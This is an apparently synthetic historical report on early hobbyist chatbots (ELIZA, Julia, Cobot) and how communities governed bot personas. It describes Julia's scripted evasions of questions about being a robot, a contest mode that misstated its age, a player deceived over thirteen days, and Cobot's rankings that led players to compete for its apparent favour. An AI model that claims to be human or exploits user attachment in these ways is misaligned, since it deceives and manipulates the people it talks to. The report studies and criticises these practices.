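# Early hobbyist chatbot communities and the governance of user-built AI personas

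## Chatbot personas, their builders and their hosts

A chatbot persona is a named character, such as a therapist, a pirate or a devoted boyfriend, that a chatbot presents to the people who talk to it. The character has a personality and often a backstory. Several companies now run sites where anyone can write a persona in a few minutes and let strangers talk to it, but the practice is decades older. From 1989 to about 2020, students, hobbyists and some academic researchers wrote talking programs and released them into text games, chat networks and small websites. Some people who met these programs thought they were human, while others argued with them or grew fond of them. The communities had to decide for themselves what a bot was allowed to do and who should disclose that it was a bot. Their experience is relevant to the rules that companies and legislatures are now writing for user-made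 personas.

Every case involves a builder and a host, who are sometimes the same person. The builder, called a "botmaster" in the early communities, writes the bot or persona. The host is whoever runs the server, network or site where the bot talks to people. The builder decides what the character is like, but the host can disconnect or delete it, which makes the host the obvious enforcer of any rule about bots.

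### How a script answers, and how a language model does

By most accounts, the first chatbot was ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. The method Weizenbaum (1966) describes in *ELIZA* requires no understanding of English. The program reads a typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a short dictionary of keywords, some of which outrank others. Each keyword has its own patterns, and each pattern has a few reply templates.

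Suppose a person types "My sister forgot my birthday, so I stayed home." "My" is a keyword in the script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix to *ELIZA*. The program changes each "my" to "your" and, because it has already found a keyword when it reaches the comma, discards the rest, leaving "your sister forgot your birthday". One of the patterns under "my" fits any text in which "your" comes before a word tagged "family", such as "sister". The pattern splits the sentence into pieces, the last of which is "forgot your birthday". The program uses the pattern's templates in turn. The first is a fixed line, "Tell me more about your family." The second adds the last piece to "who else in your family", producing "Who else in your family forgot your birthday".

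If a later sentence contains no keyword, the program gives a stock reply such as "Please go on" or brings up a statement it saved, as in "Earlier you said your sister forgot your birthday." This can make the program seem attentive to the user.

Weizenbaum kept the keywords and templates in a file he called the script, separate from the program, so that anyone could give ELIZA a different character without changing the code. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly restates what the patient says. Weizenbaum chose the part because a psychiatrist can appear to know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025), who got the original program running again in December 2024 from a printout in the MIT archives, describe the script in *ELIZA Reanimated* as holding the rules that determine ELIZA's personality. Berry, Ciston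 and colleagues (2025) list other scripts: a mathematics tutor, one for psychiatric research at Massachusetts General Hospital, one about a set of poems and a parody of Richard Nixon. The separation of a general engine from a swappable character is thus as old as the chatbot. AIML, a later language for writing hobbyist bots, still matched patterns to replies. Character cards, the files in which people now share personas, still keep the character separate from the engine.

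A language model handles the same sentence differently. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next, and it composes each reply afresh. The builder describes the persona in ordinary prose, such as "Wren is a retired ferry captain, gruff, generous and bad at birthdays", and the software puts that description ahead of the conversation. The model might then answer as Wren, "Ring her. I forgot my brother's for thirty years and he still saved me a seat." Nobody wrote that line or a template for it, and a second attempt would probably produce a different one. In *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, Shrager (2024) compares what the model has learned to a script drawn from enormous amounts of language, with no author in the usual sense. Shrager also thought that such models lose track of a conversation about as fast as ELIZA did. That is no longer true, and people grow fond of a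 persona more easily when it can refer to last week's conversation.

It is much easier to hold the author of a keyword script to a rule than the builder of a language-model persona, because the script's author can read every template the bot has. SmarterChild, which the company ActiveBuddy launched on AOL Instant Messenger in 2001, still worked this way. Hsu (2025) recounts in *SmarterChild* that staff, including schoolteachers and a rock musician, wrote all of the bot's responses. The builder of a language-model persona can check only the description. Wren's author may have intended a kind old man and still be surprised by what the persona says to a fourteen-year-old.

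### Hobbyists, text worlds and chat networks

ELIZA reached hobbyists through the magazine *Creative Computing*, which printed an imitation of it in 1977, the year the Commodore PET, the Apple II and the TRS-80 came out. The listing filled only a couple of pages and was in BASIC, the language that most home computers ran. Shrager, who wrote the BASIC version and now collects its descendants on a website, estimates that hundreds appeared over the following decades. No one knows how many people typed in the magazine's listing.

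In this report, a hobbyist is someone who builds a bot or persona without selling it as a product. The term includes a student who puts a bot into a text game and a person who writes characters for a companion site in the evenings. It also includes academics who released bots inside hobbyist communities, although they had salaries and papers to write, because the same customs applied to their bots as to everyone else's. It excludes ActiveBuddy, which had investors and whose SmarterChild bot had, by one investor's figure, more than 17 million users at its height. Weizenbaum was a research scientist rather than a hobbyist, but the report covers his program ELIZA as the ancestor of the hobbyists' programs.

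Many of the early bots lived in MUDs. A MUD, short for Multi-User Dungeon or Multi-User Dimension, is a text world shared over a network. Curtis stresses in *Mudding* that players can extend the world themselves, and that many of the social mechanisms of ordinary places operate in it. According to *A Definition*, an essay on the game designer Raph Koster's website, two students at Essex University made the first MUD in the late 1970s, and college students were playing such games over the internet by the early 1980s. In *Identity Workshop*, Bruckman describes being in Massachusetts at half past three in the morning, talking to a friend in South Carolina while their characters sit in a cabin aboard a *Star Trek* starship. Thirty-six people from around the world are logged on. The friend sees whatever Bruckman's character says or does because both characters are in the same room.

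A program can log in as a player does, and the others in the room see a name and lines of text, as they would for anyone. Julia, a robot from the early 1990s, passed as a player this way. But some bystanders in the room may know that such a player is a program when a newcomer does not.

IRC, or Internet Relay Chat, is a system for typed group conversation with no fictional setting. People use a program on their own computer to connect to one of a network of servers. It began as a way for the users of a single bulletin board (a computer that people dialled into to leave messages) to chat with each other. *Internet Relay Chat Protocol* (Oikarinen and Reed, 1993) set out its technical rules in May 1993. By then IRC had servers around the world, and the average number of users on the main network had grown tenfold in two years. The people who run an IRC server are hosts, as are the administrators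 of a MUD and the company behind a companion app.

A persona built on an open-weight language model may have no separate host. Anyone can download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and run it without the developer's involvement. A person can load the model onto a home computer, add a persona and talk to it with no company or administrator in between. The builder, host and user are then the same person, so a rule that relies on the host to restrain the builder doesn't work. The same model can also run behind a small website open to thousands of people. Whoever runs the website is then the host, though the model's developer may never have heard of them.

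### People who knew, and confided anyway

Weizenbaum's best-known story about ELIZA is about his secretary, who knew exactly what the program was. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) recalled that she had watched him work on it for a long time before she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. He went much further in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason* (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024), writing that very short exposure to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

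Writers later gave the name "ELIZA effect" to the tendency to credit a computer with more understanding than it has. Sherry Turkle's definition, which Berry and Ciston also quote, adds that people need very little interactivity to project their own complexity onto the program. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, finds the idea before ELIZA, in a 1948 report by Alan Turing, who remarked that playing chess against a machine feels like a contest with something alive. Turing also expected that an observer might see intelligence in the machine's behaviour, but only if they had not found out the rules behind it.

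The evidence from ELIZA is weak. The secretary's story is a single incident, and its only witness was Weizenbaum, who was both the program's author and her employer. A person typing something private may well want her boss out of the room, whatever she thinks of the machine. Weizenbaum also told people before their first session with DOCTOR to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to drop the role. Some of the intimacy in the transcripts must come from those instructions.

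The famous ELIZA dialogue with an unhappy young woman exists in several versions, and Berry and Ciston conclude that Weizenbaum tidied it before publication. In a printout from March 1965 she hopes to get along with her father, but in the published text it is her mother. They suggest she may be a composite of several users. They regard the secretary as real, and in August 2024 they reported that they were fairly sure of her name. Marino, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Conversations about conversational code*, also report discrepancies between what Weizenbaum published and what the code does. The accounts of how deeply people felt in 1966 are anecdotes, but the case for the ELIZA effect does not depend on these documents, because psychologists working from the 1990s onward have argued that people apply social habits to computers even while knowing that a computer has no feelings.

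The record is even thinner for hobbyist bots. *A Definition* points out that there is plenty of material on MUDs as games. However, most of the surviving evidence of how players treated the bots among them consists of transcripts that builders selected and recollections from years later. Builders are more likely to save a conversation in which a bot fooled somebody than one in which it did not. Few hobbyists had an archive. Berry and colleagues have been unable to find the source code of ELIZA's later versions, even though those belonged to a major university that had one.

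### Deception, manipulation and attachment

Complaints about chatbots tend to treat three separate problems as one. One of these is deception, which here means that a person does not know they are talking to a program. This happened with ELIZA; Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were very hard to convince that it was not human. The remedy is disclosure, in which the bot, the host or another user tells the person. Disclosure by another user who is present and knows the truth is called peer warning.

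Emotional manipulation is a bot's use of guilt, flattery, provocation or affection to change what a person does. A bot can do this even while disclosing that it is a bot. When users swore at SmarterChild, it replied with lines such as "are all humans so rude?", which scolded them while making clear that it was not human. These retorts were jokes, and Hsu credits them with some of the bot's popularity. A companion chatbot, one made for a continuing personal relationship and not mainly for tasks, might answer a goodbye with "I know I'm only a program, but I'll be so lonely until you come back." The admission is honest, but it does not weaken the emotional appeal that follows. Interviewed by Korducki (2025) in *This 1960s Chatbot Was a Precursor to AI*, the technology writer Brian Merchant attributes a similar fear to Weizenbaum, that people's wish to form relationships would leave them open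 to exploitation by whoever owned the machine.

Attachment is an emotional bond with a bot, shown when a person misses the bot, seeks it out, or grieves when it changes or disappears. Knowing that a bot is a machine does not prevent attachment. Weizenbaum's 1976 book mentions that many programmers, who understood computers better than most people, had strong emotional ties to them, often after only short exposure. This was his impression of his colleagues, and it concerned computers in general. Unlike the other two problems, attachment is not plainly a wrong. Some people want it, so a rule may do better to address what the host owes a person who has become attached than to try to prevent attachment.

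### Whether a norm carries over

A custom that worked in a text game in 1991 may be useless on a phone in 2026, and its wording will not show why. Readers can look for the reason by asking what the rule was, who could enforce it, what enforcement depended on, and whether that condition still exists. Whether the rule helped at the time is a separate question, because a community can be fully able to enforce a rule that does not help.

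Weizenbaum responded to the illusion ELIZA created by explaining how the program worked. He wrote that his 1966 paper was meant to have readers look at the program's workings and stop being impressed, since once someone explains a program "its magic crumbles away". This was a norm for builders, because only they or others who understood the code could follow it, and it depended on a program simple enough to explain. Explanation made sense as a remedy for deception, but it seems to have done little against emotional involvement, if the secretary's story is reliable, since she had watched Weizenbaum build the program. Korducki likewise reports, without giving cases, that users went on attributing empathy to ELIZA after hearing how rudimentary it was.

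The condition held even better for the hobbyists of 1977 than for Weizenbaum's readers, because anyone who copied out the BASIC listing had typed every reply template before running the program. It does not hold for a language model. A patient person can work out by hand from the printed script why DOCTOR asks who else forgot the birthday, but even the person who wrote Wren's description cannot tell from it why the captain mentioned his brother.

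## Julia, a robot that passed as a player in text worlds, 1990–1993

Julia first went online on 8 January 1990 and was still logging in to MUDs more than three years later. Its builder, Michael Mauldin, worked at Carnegie Mellon University's Center for Machine Translation, and players knew him as "Fuzzy". Mauldin told Quittner, a columnist for *Time*, that he had wanted to stage a Turing test to see whether a program could trick people into thinking it was human. He chose TinyMUD, a type of MUD in which players mostly talk and build rooms.

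Most of the evidence about Julia comes from Leonard Foner's *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (1993). Foner, an AI researcher at the MIT Media Laboratory, thought that software companies were misusing the word "agent" and offered Julia as an example of a real one. He had met the program when he was a new player, and he combined his own transcripts with logs and interviews. The study is detailed but follows only a few people, including a colleague of Foner's and the friend who had told him about Julia. Mauldin supplied the record of the longest deception and decided what to leave out of it.

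### What Julia did

Julia ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh and connected to each MUD by telnet, the same plain-text connection that human players used, so a MUD's administrators had nothing to install. Mauldin could run several copies at once, each on a different MUD and with its own store of rooms and names.

Julia served newcomers mainly as a guide. Time Traveller, the MUD where Foner met it, had 1,605 rooms by Julia's own count. Julia walked around recording where each exit led, and when a player asked the way to a room, it listed the exits to take. Many MUDs had no mail system, so Julia also carried messages. It saved what a player dictated, regularly checked who had connected, and usually walked to the recipient's room to deliver the message. At one point it held 144 messages for 98 players. It also played the card game Hearts and gave new players a few of the pennies they needed for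 building.

When a player asked for gossip, Julia repeated something it had heard somebody else say. It could also report when it had last seen a person, how they described themselves and sometimes their email address. To do this, it recorded what people said nearby, stored their descriptions, and noted whom it met or saw on the list of connected players. If a player asked for its song, Julia disclosed that it was "always logging on the sly". Foner thought the song served a serious purpose, though he conceded that asking for it was not an obvious thing to do.

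In other ways Julia had good manners. It rarely spoke unless someone addressed it, it answered a whisper (a message only one person can read) with a whisper, and it paused between steps to avoid overloading the server. Foner observed that most bots needed such social skills to avoid being quickly scrapped, and that human players who lacked them were harder to get rid of. This custom was apparently effective at preventing nuisance, but a bot could follow it and still let people think it was human.

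Julia's small talk came from pattern matching barely more complicated than ELIZA's. Mauldin listed the things people were likely to say, grouped those that called for the same kind of answer, and wrote several replies for each group. The program picked among these replies more or less at random. When nothing matched, Julia often talked about ice hockey or claimed that the last remark had scrolled off its screen. It could handle a simple follow-up question. When Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student in Foner's research group, asked how it was feeling, it answered "Terrible", and when she asked why, it said it had PMS. Foner noticed that Julia brought up its period on about two days a month. He usually avoided writing about programs as if they were people, but he called Julia "she" because it insisted so firmly that it was a woman.

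### Free code and the robots made from it

Julia belonged to a family of robots that Mauldin named Maas-Neotek, after a corporation in William Gibson's fiction. He put the code of the basic model, Colin, on a public server for anyone to copy. He withheld Julia's code because he was entering Julia in the Loebner Prize, a contest for programs that imitate people, but he told Foner that 85 per cent of the code was the same as Colin's. A hobbyist who downloaded Colin therefore started with a robot that could already draw maps, carry messages and hold a conversation, and needed only to give it a name and some lines of its own. *Bots, Demons & Dolls*, a page on Christy Dena's website, quotes Andrew Leonard's claim that Julia "inspired countless hackers" to release bots in MUDs, though nobody seems to have counted those bots.

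A related robot, Xeglon, was run by a player called elthar on a MUD named Space Madness. When Foner asked Xeglon who had written it, it named elthar and said that he had "swiped" Fuzzy's code. Foner replied that he knew how to deal with a modified Maas-Neotek. Xeglon had acknowledged his gift of a coin but then reported that he had given it nothing, so he told it to pass a bug report to elthar. The next day Xeglon greeted him with the answer that any money it received went straight to its owner, so its own count was always zero. Anyone who met Xeglon could find out who was responsible for it and send that person a complaint.

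The same code also dodged questions about whether the bot was a machine. Foner prints the two dozen patterns Colin's program used to recognise these questions, which cover "are you", "you are" and "you be" followed by words such as "robot", "computer", "program" or "simulation". Any match produced an equivocal reply. A hobbyist who copied Colin got this behaviour by default and had to remove it if the bot was to answer honestly. Foner does not record whether elthar removed it.

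### Evasions and contest mode

Two hours after the conversation about PMS, in a room full of people, Robyn asked Julia if it was human. She already knew from Foner that it was a program. Julia replied, "Is the Pope Polish?", which meant yes, since the Pope at the time was Polish. It winked when she repeated the question and acted offended when she suggested that it was a computer. When she asked once more, it said it wasn't human when it was having its period. Internet Underground's *Invasion of the Internet Imposters* (1996) prints another version of this exchange, with some different lines and no hint that Robyn already knew Julia was a program. The jokes are nearly the same in both, but the differences are a reason not to rely on the exact wording of any of these transcripts.

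Julia was much franker in answering questions that only someone who already knew it was a robot would ask. It would state how many bytes of memory it was using and where to download the code for Maas-Neotek robots. When Foner asked who had written it, Julia put him off three times before naming Fuzzy. It gave its age as two years and some months, the program's true age. But a newcomer who took Julia for a woman in Pittsburgh had no reason to ask about memory usage.

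Contest mode made Julia less honest. At an earlier Loebner Prize, a judge had asked Julia's age and it answered "1 year and 10 months", which Mauldin called a real giveaway. He then added contest mode, which altered such replies and switched off some of the quick, accurate answers that made Julia useful in a MUD. In his test log, Julia first says it is 2 years and 6 months old. When he turns on contest mode and asks again, it says 21 years and 6 months.

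Unlike the players, the judges had volunteered to be fooled, and their job was to doubt what they read. Yet the players got the more truthful version of Julia when it came to its age. Mauldin explained that Julia was meant to be helpful, so a fast and accurate reply sometimes mattered more than looking human. He made exceptions to the pretence because it interfered with the maps and messages, not because a player might want to know the truth.

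### Barry's thirteen days

In July 1992 a player started courting Julia and, by Mauldin's account, continued for 13 days. Mauldin later released about half of the log, leaving out the more indecent proposals and changing the man's name to Barry. Foner reprinted this version.

Barry noticed early that something was odd. On three separate days he asked Julia how it answered so fast. The replies were "So?", a complaint that its map was not working, and a statement that it had PMS. After the last, he promised not to bother it while it had a "chemical imbalance". When he asked if it was synthetic, Julia replied that it could not understand him. The part of Colin's code that Foner prints has no pattern containing "synthetic", so the program may have failed to match the question, and the reply may not have been an evasion. Barry then asked whether Julia was real or Memorex, a reference to a brand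 of recording tape, and it answered, "I'm as real as you are, barry."

On 21 July, Julia asked Barry whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer. He took this as a joke and decided that Julia must be real. A little later he said that he too hoped to have a baby some day, and Julia replied with the date and the time to the second, but he still thought it was real. It then claimed to be a secretary at a university that it could not name. By the end of that day's log Barry had changed his mind again. He said he gave up and asked Julia to confirm that it was a fake, and it answered, "That's what I can't tell you."

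This was deception by any reasonable definition. Barry asked sincerely, more than once, and the program gave him replies that its builder had written to keep people guessing. It is harder to say whether this was also emotional manipulation. Most of Julia's lines in the published log are greetings, stock evasions and small talk. A few are rebuffs, and Mauldin cut others along with the proposals that had prompted them. He told Quittner that Barry had mistaken the brush-offs for coyness. But twice Julia's reply to Barry was "I live for your approval," which would probably be sarcasm if a person said it to a pest. Barry said he was happy to hear it and invited Julia to his home. The program could not detect that a put-down had encouraged him, and it kept drawing from the same stock of replies. These affected Barry much as flattery would, although nobody had intended to flatter him.

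Mauldin stressed that he had not changed the program from day to day to make it respond better to Barry's advances. This makes the log more useful as a test, because no human was coaching Julia, but it also means that Mauldin did nothing during those days to make the program clearer with Barry. He may have read the log only afterwards. Neither his note nor Foner's study mentions telling Barry, or asking him before publishing the conversations, though Foner does record that another player, Lara, gave him permission to quote her. Barry's character name was also thinly disguised. Julia made up nicknames from players' names, and Mauldin left "cujmeister" and "cujdude" in the text, from which Foner worked out how the real character's name probably began.

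### The 'bot spot and the warnings

Experienced players had ways to spot a robot without speaking to it. A MUD would list everyone connected, showing how long each had been online and how long each had been idle, with the longest connected at the bottom. After a server crash disconnected everyone, people came back when they happened to try again, but a robot tried every few seconds and so tended to be first. On a list Foner saved from DruidMUCK, a MUD that had crashed a little under four days earlier, Julia had been on for three days and 19 hours and had last acted seven seconds before. Players said such a character was in the "'bot spot".

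The sign could mislead. On Space Madness the character in the 'bot spot was Phi, whom Foner knew to be human because they were friends in real life. Phi had a program that retried the connection every 144 seconds, and after the last crash it had reconnected him ten seconds before Xeglon, the actual robot. A stranger who read the list in the usual way would have taken Phi for the robot and Xeglon for a person, or at least would have suspected that Phi was a robot.

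Other players told newcomers that Julia was a robot. When Robyn first talked to Julia, over two or three hours, several people went out of their way to warn her, and she estimated that about half of the players she met did so. Foner first guessed that men were being over-attentive to a character with a woman's name. But Robyn said that female players, or at least players with female characters, had warned her too, and Foner thought that some of them may have wanted to spare her from putting emotional effort into a machine.

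Half is a striking figure for a custom that, in Foner's account, no administrator required and nobody faced consequences for ignoring. But it is one woman's estimate from one session, with no record of how many players she met. Barry's experience suggests that the custom did not always work so well. On 22 July he was in his own room with ten other characters when he asked whether Julia was real. In the published log, only KeyLime answered, saying, "It's all macros, Barry," and repeated that it was macros when he asked for more.

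This was a poor warning, because human players also used macros, which are short stored commands. Internet Underground describes "cyborgs", people whose software greeted newcomers or replied to certain words on their behalf. KeyLime may have meant that Julia was entirely a program, but the words could equally have described a woman with a well-configured computer. Barry replied that he needed to do some programming himself, and Mauldin judged that Barry still had not understood. It is also unclear why Barry had to ask at all. Someone may have warned him in the half of the log that Mauldin left out, or players may have been less protective of a man pursuing Julia than of a woman chatting with it.

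### Lara, before and after

Foner wanted to interview someone who had met Julia and did not yet know it was a robot. His friend Leira found Lara, who had met Julia on DruidMUCK a few days earlier. Foner took Lara from a busy plaza to a quieter street to talk, because he did not want another player "spilling the beans". Leira came along and also kept the secret.

To Lara, Julia seemed a dull acquaintance who only wanted to discuss hockey, yet had never heard of the Stanley Cup, the sport's main trophy in North America. Days after their first chat, Julia asked again if she was a fan, and Lara wondered if it was kidding. She later told Foner that she had tried to be sympathetic about Julia's poor social skills, had wondered whether it had a condition such as Down syndrome, and had started avoiding it after the first couple of conversations. She had also noticed that Julia was almost always online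 and seldom idle, but did not yet recognize these as the two clues that a character might be a bot.

After the interview, Lara talked to Julia for another half hour or so. Within about ten minutes she guessed from the repeated questions that Julia was a machine, and she confirmed this with somebody who knew. Foner's questions had probably made her suspicious, so her discovery does not show how quickly a player would work it out alone. Lara had also once written sample dialogue for a friend who was building a similar program. In *Being Real*, Donath (2001) considers it quite unlikely that Lara would have recognised Julia as a machine if she had known nothing about such programs. She might instead have decided, for instance, that Julia had a neurological disorder.

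When Lara found out that Julia was a program, she said she felt a little fright, giddiness, excitement, curiosity, pride and sympathy. She began testing Julia with slang and difficult questions, partly to satisfy herself that she knew more than a machine did. She was more interested in talking to it than before, but disappointed that it could say so little about itself. She also said she would want to know whether she was talking to a real person, because she would be cordial to a program but wouldn't try to become its friend. Knowing what Julia was let her decide how much of herself to put into the conversation, a decision Barry did not get to make.

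Foner claimed that passing for human made Julia more useful, even to people who knew better. Julia coped with so many ordinary sentences that players tried asking it other things and discovered what it could do. A program with a stiffer interface would have needed a manual, which most players would not have read. But Lara took Julia for a boring person and kept away, so she never found out about the maps and the messages. Foner partly acknowledged that her case counts against his claim. His argument supports letting people type plain English to a program, but a program can accept plain English without hinting that it is human. The players in his study who got the most out of Julia all knew what it was. Foner himself relied on it heavily as a beginner, after an experienced player had told him about it.

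### Leira, who missed it

That experienced player was Leira, whose name outside the MUDs was Linda Julien. She was a programmer and knew that Julia was a program. When the robot had been offline for months for maintenance, she told Foner, "You know, I really miss her." He reports that her other remarks confirmed this was more than annoyance at losing a tool. Foner was also pleased to see Julia back. He had once stayed away from Time Traveller because the robot was offline, though in his case this was because he could not find his way around without it.

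One remark from a friend is slight evidence of attachment, but it fits what Weizenbaum had seen in his secretary. No warning could have helped this friend, who knew that Julia was a robot and was sorry that it had gone. The players' customs dealt only with mistaking a robot for a person. Only Mauldin could decide when Julia came back, and there is no sign that anyone thought he owed the players notice.

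### What peer warning depended on

When peer warning worked, it was because of how a MUD was built. People met Julia in rooms that other players could walk into, and everyone in a room read the same text. Some of them had met the robot before, since Julia spent months on the same MUD under the same name, and they could warn a newcomer in one sentence. If any of these conditions is missing, the warning fails. A player who whispered to Julia had no audience, and Barry spent much of the published log trying to get it to come to his room. Foner could keep Lara from being told just by leaving the plaza. People were most likely to grow involved in private conversations, where nobody else could step in. A present-day companion persona that assures its user it is human usually does so with nobody else in the conversation.

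The warning also had to be clear, and the person hearing it needed some idea of what a chatbot was, which many players in 1992 lacked. Most people now would learn far more from "it's a bot" than Barry did.

Players who objected to the bot itself could do little. They could "kill" its character, which on some MUDs made it drop its belongings and sent it home. Julia would then refuse to speak to the attacker for days unless bribed. Internet Underground reports that fed-up players held a mock "Kill Julia" contest in 1993, but no other account seems to mention it and the magazine tells the story humorously, so it is weak evidence of wider opposition.

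Foner thought the deception carried little risk because the danger ended once a player learned the truth, and the vast majority of those who found out for themselves were not particularly distressed. He doesn't say how many players this included, and those who felt humiliated would have been the least likely to discuss it with a researcher. Barry was the obvious person to ask, but he appears only in the log. What Barry had told Julia also stayed in Mauldin's files, whether or not Barry ever learned the truth.

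Foner ended the study by suggesting that people might one day judge a program's conduct as they would a person's, asking whether it behaves appropriately in its social context, whether it distresses those it deals with, and whether it is being a "good citizen". Julia behaved appropriately by the standards of the MUDs, where it was helpful and quiet and kept out of the way. The evidence on whether it distressed people comes mostly from those who already knew it was a robot or enjoyed finding out. The question of good citizenship suits a text-matching program poorly, because Mauldin had written every evasive answer Julia gave and could have replaced any of them with an admission that it was a robot.

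## Cobot in LambdaMOO, a bot that learned from its users

Seven years after Barry courted Julia, a team of researchers put a bot called Cobot into another text world, LambdaMOO. Cobot could influence players without passing for human. It counted what they did to one another and told them the results, and it later adjusted its own remarks in response to their rewards and punishments.

### A world that governed itself

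LambdaMOO is a MUD that Pavel Curtis founded at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto in 1990. It takes the form of a mansion. Players write the rooms, the objects and most of the verbs that characters use on each other, such as "comfort" or "zap". Around 2000 it had about 5,000 active accounts.

LambdaMOO's administrators, called wizards, could delete any character. Late in 1992 they tired of settling quarrels, and Curtis announced that they would now act only as technicians, carrying out what the community decided. The Village Voice's *A Rape in Cyberspace* (1993) describes the first serious test of this policy. In March 1993 a player called Mr. Bungle used a "voodoo doll", a program that attributes actions to other people's characters, to describe sexual violence against several of them in the crowded living room. As many as 50 players called for his deletion. About 30 characters met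 but reached no decision, and a wizard who had attended then deleted the account on his own authority.

Curtis responded by building a system of petitions and ballots whose results bound the wizards. According to Stanford University's *lambda moo*, a petition needed ten signatures before the wizards would vet it, and the ballot that followed stayed open for two weeks and had to pass by two to one. Within eight months players had a command for ejecting disruptive guests and an arbitration system that could impose any punishment, including deletion. Even a deleted player could return, however, as Mr. Bungle did under another name after getting a new internet account.

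The voting may have ended before Cobot arrived. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class Notes* date the more democratic period to 1993–1996 and describe the wizards as back under the old system in 1998. Class notes are weak evidence, but Cobot's builders mention no vote on their bot. The builders set most of Cobot's limits in response to what the regulars would tolerate.

### An openly artificial resident

Charles Isbell and several colleagues at AT&T Labs built Cobot. Isbell first spent some months in LambdaMOO as a player named HFh, making friends, learning the etiquette and raising the idea of a bot. According to *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006), the team went ahead only after convincing themselves that Cobot "would not be completely unwelcome". Mauldin is not known to have asked anyone before releasing Julia. Still, Isbell's conversations did not amount to consent, since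 only the people he happened to talk to had a say.

Cobot connected by telnet from outside, as Julia had, and the server treated it as an ordinary user. The slides *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describe it as having a user's status but being known to be a bot. Its name was a clue, the project had a public website, and HFh was often in the room to answer questions.

Not everyone knew Cobot was a bot. It spent most of its time in the Living Room, next to the closet where guests first appear, and one guest told Isbell, "I thought it was a person once." The builders do not report how many others made the same mistake. Isbell also jokingly assured a player named Inimeg that Cobot was a player and always had been.

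### Counting who did what to whom

Cobot's main service was social statistics. When the user HFh typed "wave buster", everyone in the room read "HFh waves to Buster", and Cobot added one to its count of waves from HFh to Buster. It kept such counts for every user, every verb and every pair of users it encountered, and used them to answer typed questions. "Who loves me" produced a list of the people with whom the questioner interacted most, a definition that did not distinguish hugs from kicks.

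Isbell and colleagues print Cobot's answer to HFh's request, "relate me to Buster". Of the actions that HFh and Buster used on each other, 62 per cent were directed speech, 7 per cent were pokes and 3 per cent were hugs. Buster ranked 14th on HFh's list of playmates, while HFh ranked first on Buster's. Their actions were 95.9 per cent similar, but only 58.3 per cent similar if Cobot ignored common speech verbs.

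The similarity figure is a cosine, a measure that search engines also use to compare documents. Suppose Ann has spoken 12 times, hugged 4 times and poked 3 times, while Ben has spoken 12 times, never hugged and poked 5 times. The calculation has three steps:

1. Multiply the matching counts and add the results: (12 × 12) + (4 × 0) + (3 × 5) = 159.
2. Find the length of each person's list by squaring the counts, adding them and taking the square root. Ann's is √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13, and Ben's is √(144 + 0 + 25) = 13.
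3. Divide the first result by the product of the lengths: 159 ÷ (13 × 13) = 0.94.

Ann and Ben are therefore 94 per cent similar. If we leave out speech, the figure is 15 ÷ (5 × 5), or 60 per cent. Almost everyone in a chat room talks a lot, so including speech makes the score high for most pairs and less informative. The cosine also doesn't measure how active people are, so the score would stay the same if Ben did everything ten times as often.

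### Competing for rank

At first Cobot could answer only one or two questions about why it was there, and players directed about 3 of every 1,000 events in the Living Room at it. After a month of collecting data, the builders switched on its statistics feature, and the figure rose to over 50 per 1,000, more than double that of the next most popular character. There was no comparison room, but the timing makes it fairly clear that the new feature caused the increase. The figure is a poor measure of how much players liked Cobot, because every question to it counted as an interaction.

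Players discussed their results with each other. One told another, "Cobot says you act like me. Stop." A player named Spitboy began asking Cobot who was like him and then starting conversations with anyone it named who was present. Gabaldon learned that Sparklebug was 7th on his list while he was only 19th on hers, and announced, probably half joking, that he couldn't play with her so much any more.

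Sparklebug competed with HFh for a higher place among Cobot's "favorite playmates", the people who interacted with it most. When Cobot recited the list and put her ahead, she said, "I've worked SO hard to beat HFh!" Others competed to be the "most hugged". The builders had not foreseen this competition, but after seeing how people talked about their results, they had made changes to encourage players to compare themselves, such as adding rankings of one player on another's list. They later found some of the consequences severe enough to need controls, and their slides put these transcripts under the heading "Social Warping".

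Gabaldon took a tally of public events as a measure of how much Sparklebug liked him, though no one had deceived him. He knew that a program had produced the ranking, and the ranking was presumably correct. But Cobot counted only what happened in its presence, so two friends who met in a private room could rank low on each other's lists. Labeling Cobot as a bot would have given Gabaldon no new information, but a reminder of what it counted might have helped, as would leaving out the ranks.

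The playmate list comes close to emotional manipulation because it offered a show of affection in return for attention to the bot. The stakes were low and the players treated it as a game, but the list shows that a builder can make people compete for a program's apparent favour just by publishing a ranking.

### A personality from borrowed documents

Cobot at first matched patterns in players' remarks and gave stock replies, as ELIZA did. Players soon recognised the replies and asked for better ones, so the builders gave it whole documents to quote from. Cobot picked a sentence from these at random, with better odds for sentences that shared more words with the player's remark.

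The first document was the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, which attacks industrial society. Later ones included the scripts of *The Big Lebowski* and *Planet of the Apes*. With the manifesto loaded, Cobot told a player named DragonBoi about the conflict between the masses and the power-holding elite, and DragonBoi complained to Isbell that his bot was turning into a communist. Interactions rose steeply again. The builders had looked for entertaining and sometimes controversial documents to start conversations. They also noticed that players seemed to forget the senseless replies and remember the apt ones.

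There are slight signs that some users grew attached to Cobot. When it came back online and announced that it was awake, Sparklebug snuggled with it and said she had missed it. Others were less fond of it. Ratman spat at Cobot when it greeted him as a "special playmate", though he later wore a badge of the "Church of Cobot". These are weak evidence of how users felt, because they are single lines that the builders chose to print, and LambdaMOO users routinely hugged and spanked each other for fun.

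### Rewards and punishments

Until May 2000, Cobot mostly spoke only when users spoke to it. The builders then let it act on its own every few minutes, using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn rewards. *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) covers the first five months of this, from 10 May to 10 October.

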